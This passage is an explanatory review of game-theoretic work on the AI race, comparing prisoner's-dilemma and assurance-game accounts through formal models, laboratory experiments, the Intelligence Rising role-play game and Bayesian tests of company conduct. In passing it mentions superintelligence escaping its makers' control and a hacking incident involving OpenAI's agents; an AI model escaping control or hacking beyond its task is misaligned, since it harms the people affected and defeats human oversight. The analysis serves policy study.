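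How much danger a second racer adds depends on how a disaster would happen. If the first superintelligence settles the outcome, by defeating its rivals or by escaping control, only the winner's project can cause the disaster, and e is about the same as d. If a loser's system can also escape control, there are two chances of disaster. Suppose each project in the invented example has its own independent risk d, so that e = 1 − (1 − d)². Racing is then dominant if d is below 10 percent, holding back is dominant if d is above 11 percent, and the game is an assurance game only in between. The race is therefore unlikely to be a coordination failure unless the second racer adds little danger. If each racer added its own full risk, and both knew it, a danger large enough to make them want a joint halt would almost always be large enough to make each of them halt alone.

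In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a second racer adds slightly to the danger. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, but only if a racing state finishes first, so two equally capable states that both race face the full 15 percent. If one pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of finishing first (in the setting where the better state nearly always wins), and the risk falls to about 12 percent. For a state that fears defeat, this small reduction justifies pausing only if a catastrophe would be enormous.

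Their formulas show how enormous the damage from a catastrophe must be. For two equally capable states, the table gives that damage as a distance below 0, on a scale where 0 is a total defeat and 1 is a safe victory. When the damage falls between the figures in the two columns, the states are in an assurance game.

| Setting | Racing is dominant if the damage is below | Pausing is dominant if the damage is above |
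|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, more capable state usually wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, result less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the contest is less predictable, a state gains less speed by cutting corners, so restraint becomes attractive at lower levels of damage. The disaster in the invented example does damage of 4 on this scale, so the contest is an assurance game in the first two settings, and pausing is dominant in the third.

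A difference in capability widens the gap between the damage levels at which the two states pause. In the first setting, if the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning at equal speeds, it pauses whatever the other does once the damage exceeds 1.4. The trailing state keeps racing against a pausing leader until the damage reaches 3.6. Between these values, only the leader pauses.

A pause in this model makes development safe but doesn't end the contest, so two equal states that both pause still have an even chance of winning. A permanent freeze on AI would appeal more than this pause would to a state that expected to lose a fair contest, and less to one that expected to win.

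### When the prize is also the danger

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, began with a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but each side does best to sabotage the other. Root then added the possibility that AGI produces "wonder weapons", and later the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition made the competition worse. Root found conditions for cooperation only after including dangers to both sides that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) and proliferation.

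In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of weapon. They assumed that states are well informed and care above all about survival, and argued that a decisive military advantage would endanger the state that won it. In their view, AI would have to improve very suddenly to give a state such an advantage, because rivals would keep up with gradual improvement or interfere in time. AI is also hardest to control when it improves suddenly, so a state that expects a decisive advantage cannot also assume that the danger is modest.

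They considered three ways a state might race without provoking an attack, and thought all three fail. If its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, they aren't racing, so the main reason to race disappears. Secrecy is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. If rivals don't attack because they expect to win, the race is so close that nobody has a lead that would give them time to work on safety.

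Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it is more than 1/(1 + 8), or about 11 percent, confident that the other will hold back too. This is why they say inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

Another example in the same paper gives a very different figure. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and is 90 percent sure that it can control it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10 percent chance of ruin and holding back carries 20 percent, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back too. Both examples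 are assurance games, but they differ in how dangerous winning is to the winner. As a result, a rough inspection is enough in the first example, while even a very good one may not be enough in the second. A government that accepts Katzke and Futerman's logic but trusts its own engineers is in the same position as the United States in the second example.

Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that states seek power only to be safe, so a safe state gains nothing more from dominating others. If a government values supremacy for its own sake, or expects large gains from being the only one with the AI, T can rise above R again. Some leaders won't count a concentration of power at home as a loss, because those who would command the superintelligence would gain that power, and an authoritarian government has fewer checks and balances to lose.

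### How much time a rival has to respond

T is the payoff from racing while the other side holds back. It matters only if the other side keeps holding back, either because it hasn't noticed or because it can't catch up. In a one-shot game, nobody can respond. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, treats the AI race as a pre-emption game, in which a player who waits may find that the rival has already moved. Under the standard theory of investment, waiting is better when the outcome is very uncertain, but Tan offers pre-emption as the reason the United States and China speed up even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe.

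If there are many rounds, a country that races now can be worse off later. Abraham and colleagues extended their model so that AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it arrives the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, in which accelerating alone gains 20 and costs 10, for a net temptation of 10. Suppose each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint can last if it earns each country about 1.1 more in ordinary returns per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more.

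The threat of retaliation can also sustain restraint. Suppose each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. If AGI is unlikely to come soon, neither gains by accelerating first, as long as steady progress by both is better for each in every round than acceleration by both. But the threat weakens as AGI comes closer, because fewer rounds are left in which to carry it out. A government that expects AGI next year can therefore choose differently from one that expects it in 20 years, even if they agree about everything else. Root, by contrast, found that repetition made the rivalry worse. Game theory allows both results, since repeated play can sustain hostility as well as cooperation.

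In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. Suppose that a year of racing adds about 10 percent to a firm's profits, a year of racing by its rival takes away about 6 percent, and safety research moves at half of racing speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety research.

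If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits then rise by half of 10 − 6, or 2 percent a year. If the risk of disaster is below 2 percent a year, both firms prefer the race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If its rival always races, a firm adds half of 10, or 5 percent a year, to its profits by racing instead of pacing. If the risk is above 5 percent, the firm does better to slow down for a while even though its rival keeps racing, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 2 and 5 percent, permanent pacing and endless racing are both equilibria.

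When firms can see and answer each other's moves immediately, they can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. If one firm speeds up, its rival does too, so neither receives T, the payoff from racing while the other holds back. This removes the prisoner's dilemma, and only the payoffs of a deadlock, in which both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, rule out restraint.

Racing can again pay whatever the others do if firms can hide their progress for long enough. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that keep new models to themselves for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that breaks an agreement can then build a lead before anyone responds. In the example above, with a risk of 2.5 percent a year and future profits discounted at 8 percent a year, pacing can survive a delay of almost three years. The limit is that long because growth in the example is slow. If everything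 in it moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about three and a half months. This is why Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who can track a company's unreleased models.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less hopeful. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger comes from developing AI further, not from having it. If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, both eventually stop, though they may go further than a monopolist would. If firms learn this only after a delay, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops cannot count on the other to follow in time.

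They then let each firm suspect that the other may never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. Faster detection does not always help. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. At moderate trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes very fast.

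*Racing to the Precipice* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seem to disagree about whether information is dangerous because they study different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and choose only once, so they use the knowledge to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down, and can respond. A real inspection could reveal both at once. If it showed two companies that they were almost level, it could make each more tempted to cut corners even while it confirmed that both were keeping their promises.

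### Whose estimate of the danger counts?

The models that favour restraint all assume a large danger, but a government may think that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated, or that its own scientists will keep AI under control. If it puts d at 2 percent in the invented example, T is 8, and racing is dominant as long as it thinks a joint race is not much riskier. The objection is sound, because players act on the risks they perceive. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay explaining the model of Roussel and colleagues to general readers, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

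Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They point to the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about what governments would do now. Signing a declaration commits a government to little, and Donald Trump revoked one of their examples, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025. Their evidence about researchers is stronger. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With the payoffs in the invented example, the game changes at exactly 10 percent. But the researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, not of one country racing alone.

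Company leaders have commented more directly on how T compares with R. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. If they meant it, R is above T for both of them. That fits the LessWrong post's report that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of a disaster at 10 percent or more.

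A single government that thinks the risks are low can keep a race going. Suppose one government puts both risks at 5 percent and its rival puts them at 20 percent. The first government races whatever the other does. The second would hold back if the first did too, but it knows the first will race. By its own estimates, racing gives it −18 and holding back alone gives it −26, so it races as well. Promises and inspections would not help, because the second government is already right that the first will race. Evidence of the danger might help if it persuaded the first government. Abraham and colleagues leave this case out by assuming that both countries have the same estimates, but they acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the game.

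A government that is confident it can control AI may mean either of two things. If it believes it could control AI even in a headlong race, both d and e are low, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. If it believes only that it could control AI given time, d is low but e may be high, because a close rival leaves it less time. This is a game of Chicken, in which the government wants to race alone but would rather come second than race against an equal. Advocates of racing who rely on a comfortable lead to make AI safe are often describing this game, and their argument supports racing only if the rival can be made to give way.

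Part of the payoff does not depend on beliefs about AI. A company that goes bankrupt in a disaster may count only its own loss. If that loss is 20 instead of 90, T stays above R until the risk reaches 33 percent, even if the company estimates the danger accurately. Better evidence would not change its choice, but liability for the harm might. Leaders may also value victory for private reasons. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living for a very long time.

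With these exceptions, the two explanations of the race partly overlap, because both depend on an estimate of the danger to a lone racer. People who say that payoffs drive the race estimate that this danger is below the switching point, while people who say that mistrust drives it estimate that it is above. Nobody has measured the danger. With the payoffs in the invented example, two rivals who put it at 9 percent are in a prisoner's dilemma, and two who put it at 11 percent are in an assurance game. But a government persuaded to raise its estimate from 9 to 11 percent would still race unless it was 90 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

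## How do people behave when they play AI-race games?

Companies and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, so it is hard to tell how much of their conduct comes from mistrust. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter explains the payoffs to every player, so the players have to guess only what the others will do. If they still end up in a race that leaves all of them worse off, their expectations of each other are a likely reason. But the experimenter also chooses the payoffs, so the results cannot show what payoffs real companies or states face.

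### How groups slide into the worse outcome

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people play an assurance game for money. In each round, everyone privately chose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The number is like the care a company takes in an AI race where one careless rival can spoil the result for all.

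Everyone could see that the group would do best if all chose 7. But if the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50 percent. In a group of 16, each of the other 15 would have to be more than 95 percent likely to choose 7. The groups played ten rounds, and after each one players learned little besides their own earnings. Their choices quickly fell to 1 and stayed there. In some sessions, the experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number, and choices soon rose to 7. When the cost came back, they fell to 1 again, although the players had just seen everyone cooperate.

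Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributed this decline to strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the other players will choose. Several other teams found the same decline in groups of 6 to 14.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failures are the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. In the original study, players who kept the same partner reached 7, while those who changed partners did not. Later groups did better when the best outcome was worth more, when choosing a high number cost less, or when they had more rounds and could move in smaller steps. The leading AI companies have some of these advantages, since they are few, deal with each other repeatedly and can change speed gradually.

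In a related game, where payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest, groups of nine had trouble moving away from where they started in the first round. If companies behave similarly, those already racing will find it harder to slow down than it would have been to start slowly.

### When talking helps

Devetag and Ortmann also describe a 1992 experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, in which pairs of players chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 800 whatever the other player did. The risky option paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. The confidence threshold is therefore 800/(800 + 200), or 80 percent. Players changed partners each round, so they could not build trust with one person.

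When the two players could not communicate, they regularly failed to reach the better outcome. Failures were still fairly common when one player could send a message first, but they disappeared when both could send messages. One likely reason is that with a one-way message, the receiver learns what the sender intends, but the sender still has to guess what the receiver intends.

This game gave players unusually little reason to lie about their plans. A player who meant to take the 800 would get it whatever the partner did, so they had nothing to gain by promising to cooperate. In an AI race, a company benefits when its rivals slow down, even if it plans to race, so it has reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to keep the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that listeners learn nothing from such a promise, even in an assurance game. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested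 his argument in 2001, with inconclusive results. Two-way promises between AI companies may therefore be less effective than they were in this experiment.

People also cooperate for different reasons in different games. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2019), in *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, had 436 people play a stag hunt once. Those who cooperated did so mainly because they cared about the players' total earnings. Earlier research had found that people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas mainly because they think it is right. The difference makes sense because cooperating in a stag hunt is risky, while cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's own earnings even if the partner cooperates.

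### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player ran an imaginary company racing a rival for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

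Each round was a deadlock game, so the unsafe choice also earned more points within the round. A company earned 2.4 points if it alone was unsafe, 2 if both were unsafe, 1 if both were safe, and 0.6 if it alone was safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

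The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk. The experimenters set this maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs.

Two players who always choose the safe option tie and earn 50 + 9 = 59 points on average. Two who always choose the unsafe option earn 50 + 18 = 68 points if they escape a setback. With a maximum risk of r, their average is 68(1 − r), which falls below 59 when r is above about 13 percent. The same arithmetic gives all four payoffs for players who pick one option and keep to it throughout the race:

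| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |

By this measure, nobody played a prisoner's dilemma, which would require a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent. The experimenters turned the game from a deadlock into an assurance game by changing only the maximum risk.

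In the table's assurance games, the confidence threshold drops from 68 percent to 3 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. Unsafe choices should therefore have fallen sharply at the higher risk, but they did not fall at all. The players had more options than the table allows, because they could switch between safe and unsafe in any round. A player who chose the unsafe option once and the safe one in every other round would beat a consistently safe rival by half a step, at little risk.

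Domingos and Han therefore compared four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting safe or unsafe. Among these, the only equilibria at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent were the two strategies that start unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the rival. This analysis therefore also predicted a sharp fall in unsafe play between 60 and 90 percent, which did not happen. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common at 10 percent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds and allowed for the links between paired players.

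Before the race, the players chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a very risky bet. Their choice did not predict how often they developed unsafely.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose the unsafe option. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Among players who were roughly level, the odds after a rival's unsafe move were 1.9 times as high as after a safe one if the player had just played safe, and 2.8 times as high if the player had just played unsafe. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

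The evidence that falling behind makes players act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, by contrast, those further ahead tended to be more likely to choose it again. It is also hard to separate the effect of falling behind from the effect of having an unsafe rival, because a player can fall behind in this game only if the rival has chosen the unsafe option more often.

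These results fit the view that people race because they expect their rivals to race. A player who has just seen a rival choose the unsafe option may expect the rival to do it again, and so choose it too. But the player may also be retaliating, and the analysis used rivals' actual choices, not players' expectations. The researchers found the link with the rival's last move only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating it as cause and effect. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would choose the unsafe option without one.

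The setback harmed only the winner, so players could protect themselves by coming second. That would not protect them from an AI disaster that also harmed rivals and bystanders.

Even when the payoffs were known, players' choices were a poor guide to which game they were playing. Players in the 10 percent group were in a deadlock, yet they chose the safe option 36 percent of the time. Someone who saw only their choices could easily have mistaken the deadlock for an assurance game.

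### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Domingos, 2026) repeated the game with AI language models instead of people, mostly with each model playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models. The payoffs were the same for all of them, so most of this variation came from the players.

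Individual models also played much more uniformly than people. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people's games fell into all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54 percent, almost the same as people, but half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its overall average of 33 percent suggests that it also rarely chose that option at the middle level. If so, it raced in the deadlock and reached mutual restraint in both assurance games, which people did not consistently manage. But a model that plays a copy of itself and nearly always makes the same choice will nearly always be matched by its rival, which human players could not count on.

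People responded mainly to their rival's last move, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of the seven models that clearly did the same. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on which company was ahead, and two Gemini models' choices depended most on the maximum risk. Instructions changed the models' choices much more than personality changed people's. When the researchers described a model's company executive as the most risk-seeking of six types instead of the most cautious, the model's share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points.

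The models may also have misunderstood the game. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The test did not cover the seven models in the comparison with people, which may have done better. Still, Pham and colleagues found that a model's choices could change when they gave it the arithmetic or replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. Language models are therefore a doubtful substitute for people in studies of how governments or companies would behave.

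### Role-playing the whole race

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players can talk, sign treaties and spy on each other, which players in the two-company experiment could not do. Teams act as the governments of the United States and China and as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, choose policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep some of their decisions secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, partly by rolling dice.

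*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, who came from think tanks, universities, AI companies and other groups. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked on developing or governing AI, and at least 39 included someone with expert knowledge.

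The facilitators report that only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, though they give no exact count. After an agreement, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with strong research capacity was not. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing AI before safety research was complete, then keep advancing it in secret.

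Players raced even though many of them knew about the risks. In almost every game, at least one team advocated for AI safety. Yet no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games.

Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then agreed a treaty with rigorous inspections. Pausing before AI reached human level also helped, though the facilitators thought this might be less realistic. Talks that began only near the end of the game usually failed, and hurried agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. This matches the result from repeated games that the threat of retaliation weakens when few rounds remain. Agreements also tended to break down when an American election replaced a Democratic president with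 a Republican one.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper on the same game, also found that agreements were easier to reach when cooperation began early. They were easier, too, when players leaned towards helping others or recognised a common threat. Once such a threat emerged, players could sometimes excuse past spying and sabotage.

Intelligence Rising resembles the real AI race more closely than the laboratory games do, but it is weaker evidence about why players race. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then interpreted it (Gruetzemacher et al.), and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, so they may have portrayed Chinese leaders inaccurately.

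The game's payoffs are also less clear than those of a laboratory experiment. Each team has its own victory condition and everyone can lose, but the facilitators describe the contest as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Players who care mainly about winning have reason to break a treaty even if they trust their rivals to keep it, so the broken treaties may result from the game's rules as much as from mistrust.

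## What evidence could tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game?

An observer of the AI race sees only the choices that companies and governments make and has to infer their payoffs, whereas an experimenter sets the payoffs. Rivals who expect each other to race will race in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, and in both games they would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A race therefore fits both explanations equally well, however long it lasts. Economists call this an identification problem, in which two explanations predict the same observations.

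A sincere call for a binding joint slowdown rules out a deadlock, but it doesn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, because players in both would want the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player wants it because it would stop the rival from racing, and accepts the same limit on itself in exchange. In an assurance game, a player wants it because it would remove doubt about what the rival will do.

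The two games predict different behavior only when a player's rivals are credibly holding back. While everyone is racing, nobody can observe how a player would act in that situation.

One alternative is to ask the players how they rank the outcomes. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tried this for the nuclear arms race, using survey data from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite. The answers suggested a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side preferred mutual disarmament but believed that the other preferred to arm alone. If so, each side had the preferences of an assurance game but thought its rival had those of a prisoner's dilemma. A weakness of this method is that politicians like to describe their own country as the peaceful one. AI executives might describe their companies just as favorably, so their conduct is better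 evidence than their answers.

### Five tests of conduct

| Observation | Prediction in a prisoner's dilemma | Prediction in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals verifiably hold back | The player keeps racing | The player holds back too |
| The player has a comfortable lead | It tries to get further ahead | It gives up some of the lead for safety |
| Nobody enforces an agreement | It cheats if it can avoid detection | It complies as long as it expects others to |
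| The player can pay to have its own conduct verified | It pays only if rivals must do the same | It may pay even if rivals do not |
| New evidence of danger appears | It keeps racing unless the evidence changes the game | It may slow down, because it needs less confidence in its rivals |

The most direct test is how a player responds when a rival holds back, but it works only if the player knows about the restraint. Otherwise, even a player in an assurance game will race if its confidence is below its threshold. The legal affairs site Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. By that statement, Anthropic ranks mutual restraint (R) above racing while others hold back (T), which is a stronger claim than saying that a worldwide slowdown would be good. But no rival has stopped in a way that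 would let anyone check the claim.

A large lead reduces what a company loses by holding back alone. In the example with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = −7, the leader should slow down only if it sees at least a 90 percent chance that its rivals will too. If a large lead raises S to 1.9, that threshold drops to 9 percent (0.1/1.1), so the leader should slow down even if it thinks its rivals probably won't. If T and R change places, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, the leader still gains by racing whatever the others do. But a company can rarely be sure of its lead because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. A leader may also slow down because it expects to win anyway, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

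Cheating alone does not distinguish the two games, because a player in an assurance game also cheats if it suspects the others of cheating. An observer needs to know what the cheater believed about the other players. The broken treaties in the role-playing game Intelligence Rising are ambiguous for the same reason.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma would accept inspections as part of a deal that binds its rivals. It has little reason to accept them alone, because it wants its rivals to believe that it is holding back while it keeps the freedom to race. Accepting inspections alone is therefore better evidence of an assurance game than accepting them as part of a deal. Amodei committed Anthropic to unilateral verification in September 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun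 to receive employee-like access.

Such access may let secrets reach competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Rivals must therefore rely on METR's judgment. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that industry sceptics say METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. Such inspections also don't amount to restraint, since a company can open itself to evaluators and keep racing.

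New evidence of danger affects the two games differently. In the invented example in which a disaster is worth -90 and winning is worth 10, suppose the risk is the same whether one side races or both do. If the estimated risk rises from 1 percent to 9 percent, the players stay in a prisoner's dilemma and keep racing. If it rises from 12 percent to 20 percent, they stay in an assurance game, but the confidence threshold for restraint falls from 81 percent to 44 percent. A player who is 60 percent sure that its rival will restrain itself would then switch from racing to restraint.

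If the estimate rises from 9 percent to 12 percent, however, the evidence changes the game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a historical parallel. Some scientists working on the atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that the probability was small. If it had been large, the bomb race would have become an assurance game. A slowdown after alarming news may therefore show which game the players are in now, but not which one they were in before. Amodei's change of mind in 2026, which he attributed to faster progress and to a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, could have happened whichever game he was in before.

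In an assurance game, a public warning should have more effect than an equally strong private one, because it can also change what companies expect of each other. This difference should not appear in a prisoner's dilemma. An observer could look for it by comparing how a company reacts to its own internal test failures with how it reacts to incidents in the news.

### How much should one observation count?

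Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, an observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely the observation is under each. The likelihoods below are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The company then signs a joint appeal for a slowdown. If the company had a 90 percent chance of signing in either game, the observer should still consider the two games equally likely.

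Next, suppose that the company's rivals verifiably hold back, and that it holds back too, although nobody can enforce this. If the probability of that choice is 60 percent in an assurance game and 10 percent in a prisoner's dilemma, the probability of an assurance game becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86 percent

The signature does count against a deadlock. An observer might start with a probability of one third for each of the three games, and think a company would sign 20 percent of the time in a deadlock and 90 percent of the time in either of the other two. After seeing the signature, that observer should lower the probability of a deadlock to 10 percent and raise the other two to 45 percent each.

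The example uses 60 percent instead of 100 because people often fail to cooperate in an assurance game. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, examined eight earlier stag hunt experiments and ran a new one. They found that cooperation was more common when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Racing against restrained rivals is therefore weaker evidence than joining them. In the example, a company that raced would lower the probability of an assurance game from 50 percent to 31 percent (0.4/(0.4 + 0.9)).

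The observer's initial estimate also matters. Someone who gave the assurance game only a 10 percent chance would reach 40 percent after seeing the company hold back, and could reasonably still think a prisoner's dilemma was more likely.

### When repetition makes the games look alike

Companies choose more than once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player may hold back because it fears what the rival will do next, and its behavior then looks like that of a player in an assurance game.

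Let w be the value a player places on the next round relative to the current one. It combines the player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose the rival holds back until the player races, and then races forever. By racing now, the player gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. The later rounds are together worth w/(1 − w) times one round today, so holding back is at least as good when

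(R − P) × w/(1 − w) ≥ T − R, which means w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is 1/2, or 50 percent. If w is higher, the choice between always racing and holding back until the rival races is itself an assurance game. When w is 75 percent, the payoffs per round, weighted by how much the player values each round, are:

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
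| Repeated, w = 75% | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 | Assurance game |

A player who always races gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average of 2.5. The confidence threshold in the repeated game is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 33 percent. The threshold is below 50 percent, making restraint risk-dominant, only when w is above two thirds.

People in experiments respond to these conditions, though imperfectly. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. By their seventh repeated game, participants cooperated in the first round 14 percent of the time when no equilibrium could support cooperation, and 49 percent when one could. When cooperation was also risk-dominant, the rate was 56 percent. Some groups still rarely cooperated under favourable conditions, so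 the threat of future retaliation makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Restraint is weaker evidence of an assurance game when the game is repeated, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma may also hold back for fear of retaliation. If they do so 40 percent of the time rather than 10 percent, observing restraint raises the probability of an assurance game only to 60 percent.

The explanations still imply different behavior when nobody can see what a player does and when the game is about to end. A player whose restraint depends on retaliation has no reason to hold back when unobserved, but a player who really prefers R to T does. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that cooperation typically collapses near the end when participants know which round is the last. A company that sees an even chance of AGI settling the contest before its rivals can respond has a w of at most 50 percent,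 so with the standard payoffs it has no reason to hold back in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, the approach of AGI alone gives a company no reason to break an agreement that it trusts others to keep.

### What promises reveal

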